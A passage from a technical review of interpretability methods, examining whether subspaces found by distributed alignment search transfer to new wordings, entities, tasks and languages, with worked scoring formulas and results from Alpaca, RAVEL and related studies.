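Geiger, Harding and Icard value transfer, but they don't require a network's variables to transfer for the network to implement an algorithm. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it after some permitted recoding of the network's variables. They acknowledge that if every recoding is permitted, practically every network implements every algorithm, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. They are inclined to accept this minimal notion anyway, because the recoding gives a person control of the network in principle. They find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer for one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time.

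People who have seen a small sample of what a system does usually want to know what it will do elsewhere or after more training. The boundaries of the "task" are usually vague. A good explanation has to help with these predictions, so it matters how the network implements the algorithm.

Two small circuits for the hierarchical equality task illustrate the difference. The first compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. The second compares the items in the first pair, but computes the final answer in a single step from all four inputs.

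The second circuit doesn't store whether the second pair matches, but we can recover that fact by comparing the first-pair result with the final answer. The second pair matches exactly when both are true or both are false. If we call this combination of the two values a variable, the second circuit formally implements the first circuit's algorithm. But the interventions this requires are strange. To set "the first pair matches" to false, we have to replace the function that computes the final answer with one that depends only on the second pair.

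Suppose a child has learned the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child works like the first circuit, we would expect success with shapes and arrows, because only the input to one comparison changes. If the child fails, Geiger, Harding and Icard would conclude that the internal state represented, at best, sameness within some limited domain. We would have no reason to expect this success from the second circuit, because it has no separate comparison of the second pair that could take the arrows as input.

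They describe the parts we want to find as "native" to how the system works, and worry that a variable found by DAS might exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. Sutter and colleagues include the same limitation in their name for what DAS looks for, an "input-restricted" abstraction, and note that researchers take a low training loss as sufficient evidence for one. On this view, a failed transfer test shows that the original claim is too narrow to predict what happens on other inputs, but doesn't refute it for the original ones.

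### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of causal inference. They use Judea Pearl's ladder, which separates questions about whether A goes with B (association), whether changing A changes B (intervention), and whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different (counterfactual). A successful set of swaps is evidence about intervention, averaged over the prompts tested, and saying that the model has a carry variable is a stronger claim.

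Joshi and colleagues' closest example is steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If a vector reliably makes a model refuse requests, the experiment has found a way to control refusal, but the vector might still mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. To accept that the vector corresponds to a stable, reusable causal variable, they ask for transfer across distributions, specificity to a constrained subspace and, ideally, interventions that combine properly with the model's other computations.

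They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. One common pattern was generalising a finding from a single distribution. The count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal, and they concede that some authors may use these words out of convention.

Identifiability, or whether the data can distinguish between competing explanations, is the more useful idea for designing a test. If sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, no amount of that data can show which of them a subspace carries. The researcher needs inputs on which one changes without the other. A transfer test therefore has to change the specific feature that the fit is suspected of relying on, and a large change to something else won't help.

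Causal inference has a theory of transportability, which states when an effect measured in one population should hold in another, given how the two differ. Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability research has largely not adopted it. They leave open whether researchers could use it to predict, before making an edit, which prompts the edit will work on. For now, researchers mostly have to find out by testing.

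### What a score on one distribution guarantees

Some of this can be made precise. IIA is an average over pairs, so we can break it down by kind of pair:

IIA = Σ p_k · IIA_k,

where p_k is the share of pairs of kind k and IIA_k is the score on that kind. Suppose that 90% of pairs are of a kind on which swaps always work, and 10% are of a kind on which they work 40% of the time. The overall IIA is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. If a new test set contains the two kinds in equal numbers, IIA falls to 0.70 even though nothing about the subspace or the network has changed. The average is safe against any change in the proportions only if the subspace scores equally well on every kind. And if the test contains a kind that was absent before, such as questions in another language, the old score puts no limit on the new one. The only basis for a prediction there is the argument about mechanisms.

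Work on robust abstraction tries to fill part of this gap. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, distinguish three strengths of abstraction by the environments in which it must hold. An environment is a probability distribution over the background factors that feed a causal model. An exact abstraction must hold in one environment, their own robust abstraction in a chosen set, and a uniform abstraction in all of them. A uniform abstraction relates the deterministic mechanisms of the two models, whatever the inputs. This formalizes the strongest claim one could make for a genuine variable, but learning a uniform abstraction would take data from infinitely many environments.

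Their method starts from the observed environment and draws a ball of radius ε around it, containing every environment within a certain Wasserstein distance. (This distance measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.) Training then looks for the abstraction map τ with the smallest worst-case error:

min over τ of max over ρ in the ball of error(τ, ρ).

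The error is the mismatch between the result of intervening on the detailed model and then abstracting, and the result of abstracting first and then making the corresponding intervention on the simple model. With ε = 0, the method reduces to ordinary training in one environment. Felekis and colleagues report that robust training beat existing methods when the environment shifted.

These experiments use structural causal models, in which every variable and its noise term is explicit, and the learned maps are linear. It is unclear how to define the ball for language models, because there is no agreed measure of distance between an English question and its Turkish translation. It is still useful to report the worst case. If a subspace scores 1.00 on four new wordings and 0.50 on a fifth, the average is 0.90, and a reader who sees only the average will miss the failure on the fifth wording.

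### Kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" refers to very different changes. The price question from the Alpaca experiments (whether an amount lies between two bounds) can illustrate them.

| What changes | Example | A pass counts against a subspace that… |
|---|---|---|
| Items, within the same template | Prices and bounds absent from training | works only on memorised pairs |
| Wording | "Is $1.50 at least $2.50 and at most $7.50?" | depends on particular words in the instruction |
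| Added context | An unrelated paragraph before the question | depends on the question coming first |
| Output format | "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No" | works by raising the probability of the word "Yes" |
| Value range | Prices in the hundreds of dollars | depends on the particular numbers in training |
| Task | Whether a date falls between two other dates | is specific to prices |
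| Language | The same question in Turkish | depends on English words |

As the new inputs become less like the old ones, passing the test becomes stronger evidence for the subspace, and failing becomes weaker evidence against it. If a subspace stops working when someone rephrases the question, it is hard to defend as the model's variable for comparing prices. If it fails on dates, the model may compare dates by some other mechanism, and the subspace could still be right about prices. It therefore helps to change one thing at a time. If the subspace failed on Turkish questions about dates, it would be hard to tell whether the change of language or the change of topic was responsible.

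Surviving a change of context does not establish what a subspace represents. Suppose a researcher mistakes a direction that means "the answer is yes" for one that means "the price exceeds the lower bound". The direction could survive new wordings and new languages, because the model needs to represent an affirmative answer in all of them. To distinguish the two interpretations, a test needs pairs of inputs for which they predict different answers. For example, the base input could have bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 dollars and a price of 9.50, so that its answer is "No", and the source input could be one whose answer is "Yes". Both prices exceed their lower bounds, so swapping the hypothesised variable should leave the base answer at "No", whereas swapping the affirmative direction would change it to "Yes". A transfer test needs pairs like this in the new context as well.

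A swap that takes both the base and the source from the new context tests whether the same directions carry the variable there. Taking the source from the old context, while keeping the base in the new one, also tests whether a given value has the same coordinates in both.

The second, cross-context design is stricter. Suppose that along some direction, a carry of 1 sits at +1 and a carry of 0 at −1 in digit sums, while in word problems they sit at +3 and +1. Swaps between word problems would work perfectly, but moving a carry of 1 from a digit sum into a word problem would write in +1, which means a carry of 0 there. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* used the cross-context design, moving vectors between domains. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of arithmetic in text and images, took base and source from the same new condition. Results from the two designs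 aren't directly comparable.

### Scoring a transfer test

Raw IIA can mislead in a new context, because the score of an edit that does nothing and the rough ceiling set by task accuracy may both have changed. A simple correction is

transfer score = (IIA − b) / (a − b).

Here b is the no-swap baseline (the share of pairs on which the unedited model gives the answer predicted for the swap), and a is the unedited model's accuracy on the new inputs. A score of 0 means the swap did no better than the baseline, and a score of 1 means the model with the swap matched the causal model's predictions as often as the unedited model solves the task.

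In an invented example, the baseline is 0.20. On the original inputs, the model has an accuracy of 0.98 and the swaps reach an IIA of 0.94, so the transfer score is 0.74 / 0.78 = 0.95. On new wordings, accuracy is 0.70 and IIA is 0.63, so the score is 0.43 / 0.50 = 0.86. The raw IIA drops by 0.31, but the transfer score drops by only 0.09. Most of the drop in IIA comes from the model's lower accuracy on the new wordings.

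The baseline will usually change too, so it needs measuring separately in each context. If a fifth of the pairs keep the same answer after the swap, an unedited model scores about 0.196 if its accuracy is 0.98, but only about 0.14 if its accuracy is 0.70. With a baseline of 0.14, the second score would be 0.49 / 0.56 = 0.88.

#### The ceiling is a convention

The transfer score is above 1 when IIA exceeds task accuracy, as it did in Alpaca. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a similar ratio, in which the denominator is the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at every remaining layer. That ratio can also exceed 1, because its denominator is a reference point and not an upper bound.

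The model's unfiltered accuracy is the wrong ceiling if the researcher has kept only the pairs the model answers correctly, as Mueller and colleagues did in their 2025 benchmark. Suppose the swaps reach 0.90 on the filtered pairs, the unfiltered accuracy is 0.70, and the baseline b is 0.20. Using the unfiltered ceiling then gives a meaningless score of 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4. On filtered pairs the model's accuracy is 1 by construction, so the formula becomes (IIA − b) / (1 − b). *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses this form for ordinary accuracy, with b as the score of the best constant answer. However, if the model solves only 30% of the new questions, the filtered result describes only that 30%.

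Wu and colleagues ran the opposite experiment on Alpaca, with 1,000 examples that the model answers wrongly. Task accuracy was 0 by design, but IIA was far above 0, and its pattern across layers and tokens still correlated strongly with the original pattern. They took this as a sign that the model uses the same mechanism when it errs and only narrowly misses the right output.

The correlation between the patterns is more convincing evidence for this than the level of IIA. With only two possible answers, a model that gets the base question wrong will match the prediction whenever the swap is supposed to reverse the right answer, even if no swap is made. The no-swap baseline could therefore be far above 0 too.

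The ceiling can also be the score of a fresh subspace trained on the new context. The transfer score then measures how much of what DAS can find there the old subspace already captures. If a fresh subspace reached 0.66 in the example above, the old one would score 0.43 / 0.46 = 0.93. However, part of the fresh subspace's score may come from fitting, which would make the ceiling too high and the old subspace look worse than it is. *Beyond the Readout* normalises its results by destination to allow for differences in how well interventions can work in each condition. It uses a random subspace as the baseline and compares every combination of three source and three destination training runs.

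#### What to report beside the score

A transfer score should be reported alongside the score on the original distribution. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a Boundless DAS search for the carry at two stages of a model's post-training, using 1,024 training pairs of four-digit problems. The subspaces took up about half of the activation space.

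| Checkpoint | Tuning pairs (256) | Held-out pairs (64) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Full | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The search found hardly anything that worked on the tuning pairs, so the held-out figures in the right-hand column are not evidence that a carry subspace failed to transfer. Those figures also correspond to just 1 and 8 successes out of 64.

Small samples are a bigger problem after normalisation, because dividing by a − b magnifies the noise. With an accuracy of 0.30 and a baseline of 0.20, any error in IIA grows tenfold. For 200 pairs and an IIA of 0.30, the standard error is about 0.03, which becomes 0.3 on the transfer score. When a model can barely do the new task, the score therefore gives little evidence about whether the subspace survived.

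A more basic limitation is that IIA checks only the final answer. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out that even a perfect IIA doesn't certify a causal abstraction, because intermediate variables may still behave wrongly. They tested over thirty metrics on ten systems with known explanations, each paired with deliberately broken versions. The only metrics that reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones were causal metrics that also intervened on the parts of the system the explanation leaves out. For a transfer test, this suggests editing the rest of the activation too, to check that it doesn't also carry the variable, even if IIA is high in many new contexts.

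### Why the angle between subspaces is not enough

It would take less work to train one subspace in each context and check whether they point the same way. The standard measure uses principal angles. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of these angles. The first angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and the next is between the closest pair perpendicular to those. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, averages the cosines, so 0 means the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 means they are identical or one contains the other.

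A wide angle between two subspaces doesn't show that they have different functions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a carry of 1 gives (1, 1), a carry of 0 gives (−1, −1), and later layers use only the first coordinate. Swapping along (1, 0) changes only the first coordinate, while swapping along (0.71, 0.71) changes both, but the two swaps produce the same output. Both directions therefore have an IIA of 100%, although they are 45 degrees apart.

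This can easily happen in real networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with an explicit extra subspace, the behavioural null-space, for activity that has no effect on behaviour. Two training runs could learn subspaces that include different parts of this null-space but still control the same variable.

A small angle between two directions doesn't guarantee that swapping along them has the same effect either. Suppose the base is (−1, 0), the source is (1, 0), and later layers compute the first coordinate minus seven times the second. Swapping along (1, 0) raises the result by 2. The direction (0.99, 0.14) is about 8 degrees away, with a cosine of 0.99, but swapping along it adds roughly (1.96, 0.28), which raises the result by only about 1.96 − 1.94 = 0.02.

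In language models, *Beyond the Readout* found partial causal transfer of the subspaces for arithmetic results, both between operations and between text and images. The planes that encode numbers periodically aligned only weakly across text and images. Because these planes and the transferred subspaces are different structures, weak alignment of one doesn't directly contradict causal transfer of the other.

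*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) found angles more informative. Intervening on one category's subspace strongly affected another category mainly when the principal angles between their subspaces were small. Showing this still required testing the interventions on held-out prompts and comparing them with random subspaces.

Angles between subspaces should also be compared with a baseline for random subspaces of the same size. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random 16-dimensional subspaces have an average cosine of about 0.05, so even a value of 0.3 would be notable. For two random subspaces that each fill half the space, the average squared cosine is 0.5. *Arithmetic in the Wild* compares its 16-dimensional subspaces with 1,000 random pairs of the same size, and finds that the subspaces for the output concept become much more similar than chance around layers 16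 to 20. This similarity is a good reason to try a swap from one task to another at those layers, but it doesn't show that the swap would work.

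## Do the subspaces survive new wording, added context and unseen entities?

To test whether their good results on Alpaca depended on the particular questions they had used, Wu and colleagues froze the learned rotations, then changed the price range, put unrelated text in front of the instruction, and replaced the answer words. The best subspaces performed almost as well as before. In later work, subspaces often did much worse on a harder test, which used people, places and objects that were absent from training.

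### Four ways to answer the price question

Wu and colleagues had trouble finding a task for Alpaca that needs an intermediate step, because the open models of 2023 with 7 to 30 billion parameters failed at most of the puzzles the team tried. Even with the price question, they kept the gap between the two bounds within 2.50 to 7.50 dollars, because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range.

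They compared four causal models, all of which always give the right answer:

- **Lower bound only.** One true-or-false variable stores whether the price exceeds the lower bound. The final step checks the upper bound.
- **Both bounds.** Two true-or-false variables store the two comparisons, and the answer is yes if both are true.
- **Midpoint.** The model finds the middle of the range and checks whether the price is within half the range's width of it. For 3.50 to 8.50 dollars, the midpoint is 6.00 and half the width is 2.50, so a price of 9.50 is too far away.
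- **Whole range.** A single variable stores both bounds together and passes them to the final step.

The two models that check bounds fitted Alpaca much better than the midpoint and whole-range models. Wu and colleagues trained a separate alignment at each of seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The midpoint and whole-range models had middling scores everywhere, while the two that check bounds had high scores concentrated in a few places. Their variables were fully formed around layer 10, at a token shortly after the price. Their scores fell at the next few tokens, then rose again at the last token, just before the answer.

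This map of scores was a second measure in the robustness checks. The best IIA is a maximum over many layers and tokens, so it could stay high even if the variable had moved to a different layer or token. A high correlation between the old and new maps shows that the subspaces still work at the same layers and tokens.

### New ranges, added text and new answer words

| Questions | Causal model | Task accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation with the original map |
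|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, random ranges | Lower bound only | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Original, random ranges | Both bounds | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| One fixed range, used in training | Lower bound only | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| A different fixed range | Lower bound only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Unrelated text in front | Both bounds | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" as answers | Both bounds | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

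For the price range, Wu and colleagues trained a new alignment using only the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then tested it on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. This is a good test of whether the subspace stores a comparison with the lower bound or just a fact about the price. With a base price of 1.50 and a source price of 4.00, only the source price exceeds the new lower bound, so the swap should turn "No" into "Yes". If the subspace had instead learned "the price is above 5.49", it would hold the same value for both prices, and the answer would stay "No" after the swap. The IIA of 0.95, equal to the task accuracy, makes it very unlikely that the subspace stores such a fixed threshold.

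The added text was one of twenty short prefixes written by GPT-4, such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams." The prefixes moved the question to a later position in the prompt, so a subspace tied to particular positions should have failed. The change was still mild, because each prefix was at most a sentence or so and had nothing to do with prices or comparisons.

With new answer words, which should defeat a subspace that only makes "Yes" more likely, the best IIA was 0.83 too. (Wu and colleagues describe the losses as 2% for added text and 1% for new answer words, but their table has the same fall in both cases, from 0.86 to 0.83.)

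In this check, the map of IIA across layers and tokens is more informative than the maximum IIA. IIA dropped at the last token in the top few layers, and excluding those positions raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network merges the variables with the output words only at the end. A researcher who had trained a subspace only at those late layers would have seen a good score on the original questions and a poor one with "True" and "False", because the subspace would have at least partly represented the word "Yes". The check therefore separated two sorts of subspace that came from the same training procedure.

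Drops of 0.03 are also not much larger than sampling noise. If each check used 1,000 examples, like the main test, the difference between two scores in this range has a standard error of about 0.016. Alpaca's own accuracy also fell by 0.01. If the random-rotation baseline b stayed at 0.50, the transfer score defined earlier fell from 0.36 / 0.35 = 1.03 to 0.33 / 0.34 = 0.97.

#### What the Alpaca checks could have caught

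Reviewers asked whether IIA was well calibrated, and Wu and colleagues responded with a control on a LLaMA-7B model (Alpaca's architecture) with random weights. Boundless DAS reached an IIA between 0% and 69% on the model's first layer, depending on the token. IIA fell to 0% on all the robustness checks, and also when they moved the alignment to a random model with a different seed. They regard this as definitive evidence that the checks expose structure that arises by chance.

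I think that is too strong, because the control was easy to reject. A constant answer would have scored 66% on the same data, so the random model's subspaces had barely learned anything about the question. Wu and colleagues explain that subspaces near this level pushed the output towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. A final score of 0% also means that the edited model had stopped producing the right kind of answer, since an arbitrary choice between two valid words would usually be right some of the time. The checks rejected a subspace that forces certain words out of one network on one set of prompts, but they weren't tested on one that had learned to tell the cases apart.

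The published checks in the same study cover only the two hypotheses that had succeeded. A harder control would have been to check the midpoint and whole-range alignments too, which had scored somewhat above their baseline on the trained model even though Wu and colleagues judged both hypotheses inaccurate. If the subspaces for these rejected hypotheses had kept their scores under new wording, we would know that surviving such changes is weak evidence. If their scores had collapsed, the case for the test would be much stronger.

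### RAVEL: separating new entities from new templates

Prices are convenient for testing transfer because unseen prices are still numbers. Facts about people and places are different, since we can infer little about one physicist's birth year from another's. *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models; Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a benchmark around such facts. It addresses the problem that one activation holds many attributes of an entity at once. For example, the vector for "Paris" has to support answers about its country, continent, language and time zone.

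The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each attribute, a method has to find a part of the activation that passes two requirements:

- **Cause.** Swapping that part must change the attribute. If the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is a sentence about Tokyo, the model should now answer "Asia".
- **Isolation.** The same swap must leave other attributes alone. If the base is "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French".

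The Cause score is the share of swaps that produce the source entity's value. The isolation score, Iso, is the share that preserve the base entity's value, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score gives them equal weight:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

An edit that does nothing scores about 50% on the benchmark, because it gets nearly full marks for Isolation and almost none for Cause. A score of 57% is therefore only a little better than making no edit.

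Huang and colleagues used Llama2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, and kept entities and prompts on which it was usually right. They split the data in two ways. The Entity split puts half of the entities in the training set and a quarter in the test set, and uses the same prompt templates throughout. The Context split divides the templates in the same proportions but keeps the entities the same. The templates range from ordinary sentences to fragments of structured data with fields for a city and its continent.

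#### Multi-task DAS

Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Nothing in its loss penalises a continent subspace that also changes the language. Multi-task DAS adds that penalty:

Loss = Loss_Cause + the average of Loss_Iso over the other attributes.

For a continent subspace, the usual examples swap in Tokyo, and the target is "Asia". The added examples also swap in Tokyo, but the prompt is about language, so the target remains "French".

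| Method | What it swaps | Unseen entities | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | Directions along which activations vary most | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features learned without labels | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Directions a classifier needs to read the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neuron mask | Single neurons, trained on swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
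| Multi-task neuron mask | The same, with the isolation penalty | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | A subspace, trained on swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, with the isolation penalty | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS and multi-task DAS do best on both splits. Unlike the first four methods in the table, they train on swaps, which gives them an advantage because the benchmark scores methods on swaps.

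#### New entities are harder

The overall scores suggest that DAS copes equally well with new entities and new templates. This is misleading, because the two components move in opposite directions. Averaging the published scores over the five types of entity gives:

| Method | Cause, unseen entities | Iso, unseen entities | Cause, unseen templates | Iso, unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 47.7% | 65.2% | 63.5% | 51.1% |
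| Multi-task DAS | 32.5% | 87.8% | 48.2% | 83.0% |

With both methods, Cause is about 16 percentage points lower for new entities than for new templates. The comparison is more convincing for multi-task DAS, because its isolation is similar on the two splits. Ordinary DAS may have struck a different balance between Cause and isolation on each split. A bigger subspace raises Cause and lowers isolation, and Huang and colleagues chose the size that gave the best overall score on development data.

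The gap is even clearer for some individual attributes. For a laureate's country of birth, multi-task DAS had a Cause score of 72.8% with new templates and 28.0% with new laureates, at almost the same isolation. The Cause scores were 61.5% and 19.8% for the colour of an object, and 27.4% and 4.0% for the year of a Nobel Prize.

Cities are the exception, with multi-task DAS averaging a Cause score of 57.1% on unseen cities and 55.4% on unseen templates. For the language attribute, the score was 51.7% on unseen cities but only 20.0% on unseen templates, so new wording isn't always the easier test.

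The choice of layer may be part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues swapped city attributes at layer 16 and the attributes of all other entity types at layer 7. When they tested the country subspace at successive layers, subspaces from early layers failed on unseen cities, and Cause became fairly high only from layer 8. Isolation then improved from 0.5 to 0.8 by layer 16. At an early layer, the facts about an entity may not yet be in a common format. It's unclear whether later layers would have helped with laureates or objects.

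These figures compare one shift with another, not with training conditions. *RAVEL* reports no scores on familiar entities with familiar templates, so we can't tell how much of the low Cause score for new laureates is due to the change of entities.

#### Recognising an entity or reading an attribute

The Context split has a weakness, because linear probes can do well on new templates without generalizing to new entities. At layer 7, they predicted nearly every attribute with 100% accuracy on new templates. On new entities, their accuracy was 96% for a city's continent, 63% for a laureate's country of birth, 8% for the prize year and 1% for the birth year.

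A probe trained on Marie Curie can give the right birth year in a new sentence just by recognising her name, so it can pass the Context split by memorising a list. A swap subspace could do something similar by learning a direction that happens to separate the training entities in the right way. The same shortcut let alignment maps succeed on a random Pythia model when names recurred in the test sentences. Testing on new entities removes it.

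The problem is different for the past tense of verbs, where the subspace transferred to unseen verbs but did not isolate the past tense. DAS had a Cause score of 92.0% on unseen verbs. A probe can't predict their past tenses, since each one is a label it has never seen, but a swap only has to move the information for the model to produce the past tense itself. However, isolation was 11.9%, so the swap nearly always changed the verb's other attributes too, because it moved the whole verb. With the isolation penalty, isolation rose to 88.4% but Cause fell to 1.2%.

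This subspace would have scored very well as "the past tense" on a transfer test that measured only Cause. It does carry something that works on new verbs, but the label is wrong. Every supervised method also had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest that changing one attribute in each pair seems unavoidably to affect the other. If so, there may be no separate country variable to find, even if a country subspace transfers well.

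### What the 2025 benchmark holds out

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes three of RAVEL's city attributes, adds other tasks, and uses newer models. In its causal-variable track, researchers submit a location and a subspace for each variable, and a public leaderboard compares the results. The table gives IIA at the best layer for DAS and for swapping the whole activation.

| Variable | Gemma-2 2B: DAS | Gemma-2 2B: whole activation | Llama-3.1 8B: DAS | Llama-3.1 8B: whole activation |
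|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token, simple multiple choice | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answer position, simple multiple choice | 93% | 77% | 91% | 68% |
| Answer token, school science questions | 94% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Answer position, school science questions | 88% | 74% | 84% | 72% |
| Continent of a city | 85% | 62% | 83% | 62% |
| Language of a city | 70% | 56% | 70% | 57% |
| Country of a city | 67% | 57% | 64% | 53% |
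| Carry in addition | 35% | 35% | 65% | 45% |

The subspace for the position of the right answer is the clearest success. DAS had only about 100 simple questions for training, each asking for the colour of an object already described in the prompt. In some pairs, the source and base use different choice letters. If the right answer is third in the source, the edited model has to give the base's third letter. A subspace that only carried a letter from one prompt to the other would fail on these pairs.

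DAS's results on the city attributes are less impressive. Its best scores for country are 67% and 64%, but an edit that does nothing would score at least 50%, because half of the prompts ask about an attribute that isn't being swapped. DAS clearly fails on the carry, where in Gemma it does no better than swapping everything.

Most of this track tests whether methods can find a subspace, not whether the subspace holds up when the data distribution changes. The benchmark's task descriptions mention one deliberate change of distribution, in the private test set for indirect object identification (the "Mary and John" sentences). That set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data. Researchers can't see it and must upload their subspaces for evaluation, which prevents them from tuning a method to the test.

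Unfortunately, this is also the task with the least evidence about transfer so far. The baseline results cover only four attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) in GPT-2 Small, a much older model. The metric is squared error rather than IIA, measured against the causal model's predicted gap between the two names' scores. DAS did modestly better than swapping whole head outputs, with errors of 2.20 versus 2.45 for the repeated name's position and 2.08 versus 2.82 for its identity. The results don't compare familiar names with new ones, so they don't show whether performance drops on new names.

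### A carry subspace that never worked

The more recent search in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also failed to find a working subspace for the carry, with IIA of at most 9.4% on tuning pairs and 12.5% on held-out pairs. Because the subspace did not work even on the tuning pairs, this result does not show a failure to transfer. The model was Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published post-training checkpoints. The SFT checkpoint comes after supervised fine-tuning, and the Full checkpoint comes after all stages, including reinforcement learning.

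The held-out pairs didn't test a new context either, because they followed the same strict rules as the training pairs. In each pair, the two problems differ in the carry into the tens or hundreds column, their answers share the digit to the right of that column, and swapping the carry must change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, 1234 + 1453 = 2687 has no carry into the tens column, while 2128 + 3319 = 5447 does, and both answers end in 7. Moving the carry from the second problem into the first should give 2697. An edit that does nothing gets no credit on these pairs, unlike on the random pairs used in other studies.

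The study reports no score on the 1,024 training pairs, so it is unclear whether the search failed to fit them or memorised them and failed on the rest. Either way, it found no subspace that worked on new examples of the same kind, and without one a transfer test is not meaningful.

With only 64 held-out pairs, the Full checkpoint's 8 successes also leave a wide margin. The usual 95% interval for a proportion (Wilson's, which behaves well in small samples) is

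(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.125, n = 64 and z = 1.96, this becomes (0.155 ± 0.086) / 1.060, or about 6% to 23%. Full's tuning score of 9.4% is well inside that range, so we have no evidence that the held-out pairs were easier or harder than the tuning pairs. Even 23% would be a poor score for a subspace that takes up half of the activation.

The two checkpoints failed in different ways. For Full, the swap preserved the other digits in 90.3% of cases but changed the target digit in only 14.1%, so it mostly had no effect. For SFT, it preserved the other digits in only 62.5%, so it often damaged the answer without moving the carry.

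This could be because the study searched in the wrong place, or because the model stores the carry non-linearly or across several tokens. The study tried Boundless DAS at four layers and two positions. It also tried replacing whole activations, after screening every boundary between layers on 16 problems. The main version of that test replaced the activations at the last eight tokens before the column's calculation, and it never produced the predicted answer on 64 new pairs. This makes it less likely that the restriction to a linear subspace is the only problem. Probes could still partly read the carry. At the end of the prompt, they predicted the carry leaving a column with about 72% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common value. The model may not use a carry variable in the way the school algorithm requires.

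### How to read the size of a drop

The near-zero losses in Alpaca are most informative around layer 10, where the subspace can't depend much on the question's position in the prompt, on one price threshold, or on the words "Yes" and "No". A subspace that relied on any of these should have failed. They are weaker evidence that the subspace survives rewording, because the instruction stayed almost the same. *RAVEL*'s templates vary the wording much more, and multi-task DAS changed the right attribute in only about half of those cases. Without a score on familiar templates, we can't attribute the failures to the new wording.

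Losses on new entities are the largest, but they are harder to interpret. The argument for transfer assumes that a genuine variable comes from a mechanism that also runs on new inputs. Comparing a price with a bound fits that assumption. A laureate's birth year may not, because the model can't compute it and must have stored it separately for each person. When a subspace for birth years fails on new laureates, it may have fit only the names in the training data. But the model may also have no common format for birth years at the layer being studied. In that case there was no general variable to find there, and the failure reflects the network as much as the search.

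## Do the subspaces carry over to other tasks, constructions and languages?

Changing the prices, prefixes or names does not change the task. A more demanding test applies the subspace to a different kind of sentence, language or question. Researchers ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, on grammar and on sentences about beliefs and fictions, and the subspaces usually worked better than the controls. The reason is harder to establish, because if all the tasks end in the same few answer words, a direction that only pushes the model towards one of those words will also transfer.

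### Fillers and gaps

In "I know who the man liked", nothing follows the verb "liked", because its object, "who", comes earlier. Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it needs an object such as "him" to be complete. Questions, relative clauses and several other English constructions pair a filler with a gap, and linguists largely agree across theories that these constructions have much in common. If a language model uses one variable to track whether a sentence has a filler but no gap yet, a subspace that captures that variable in one construction should work in the others.

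In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested this on seven constructions. For each one, they built minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible but require different next words.

| Construction | With a filler | Next word | Without a filler | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | . | I know that the man liked | him |
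| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | . | I wonder if the man liked | him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | ? | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | . | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
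| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | . | Actually, the man liked | the boy |

They used DAS to learn a single direction at each layer and at each position from the filler to the verb. With "I know that the man liked" as the base and "I know who the man liked" as the source, replacing the base's value along that direction with the source's should make the model predict a full stop instead of "him". In some runs they trained on one construction and tested on the rest, and in others they trained on all but one and tested on the one left out. The main results are for Pythia-1.4B, and models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters behaved similarly.

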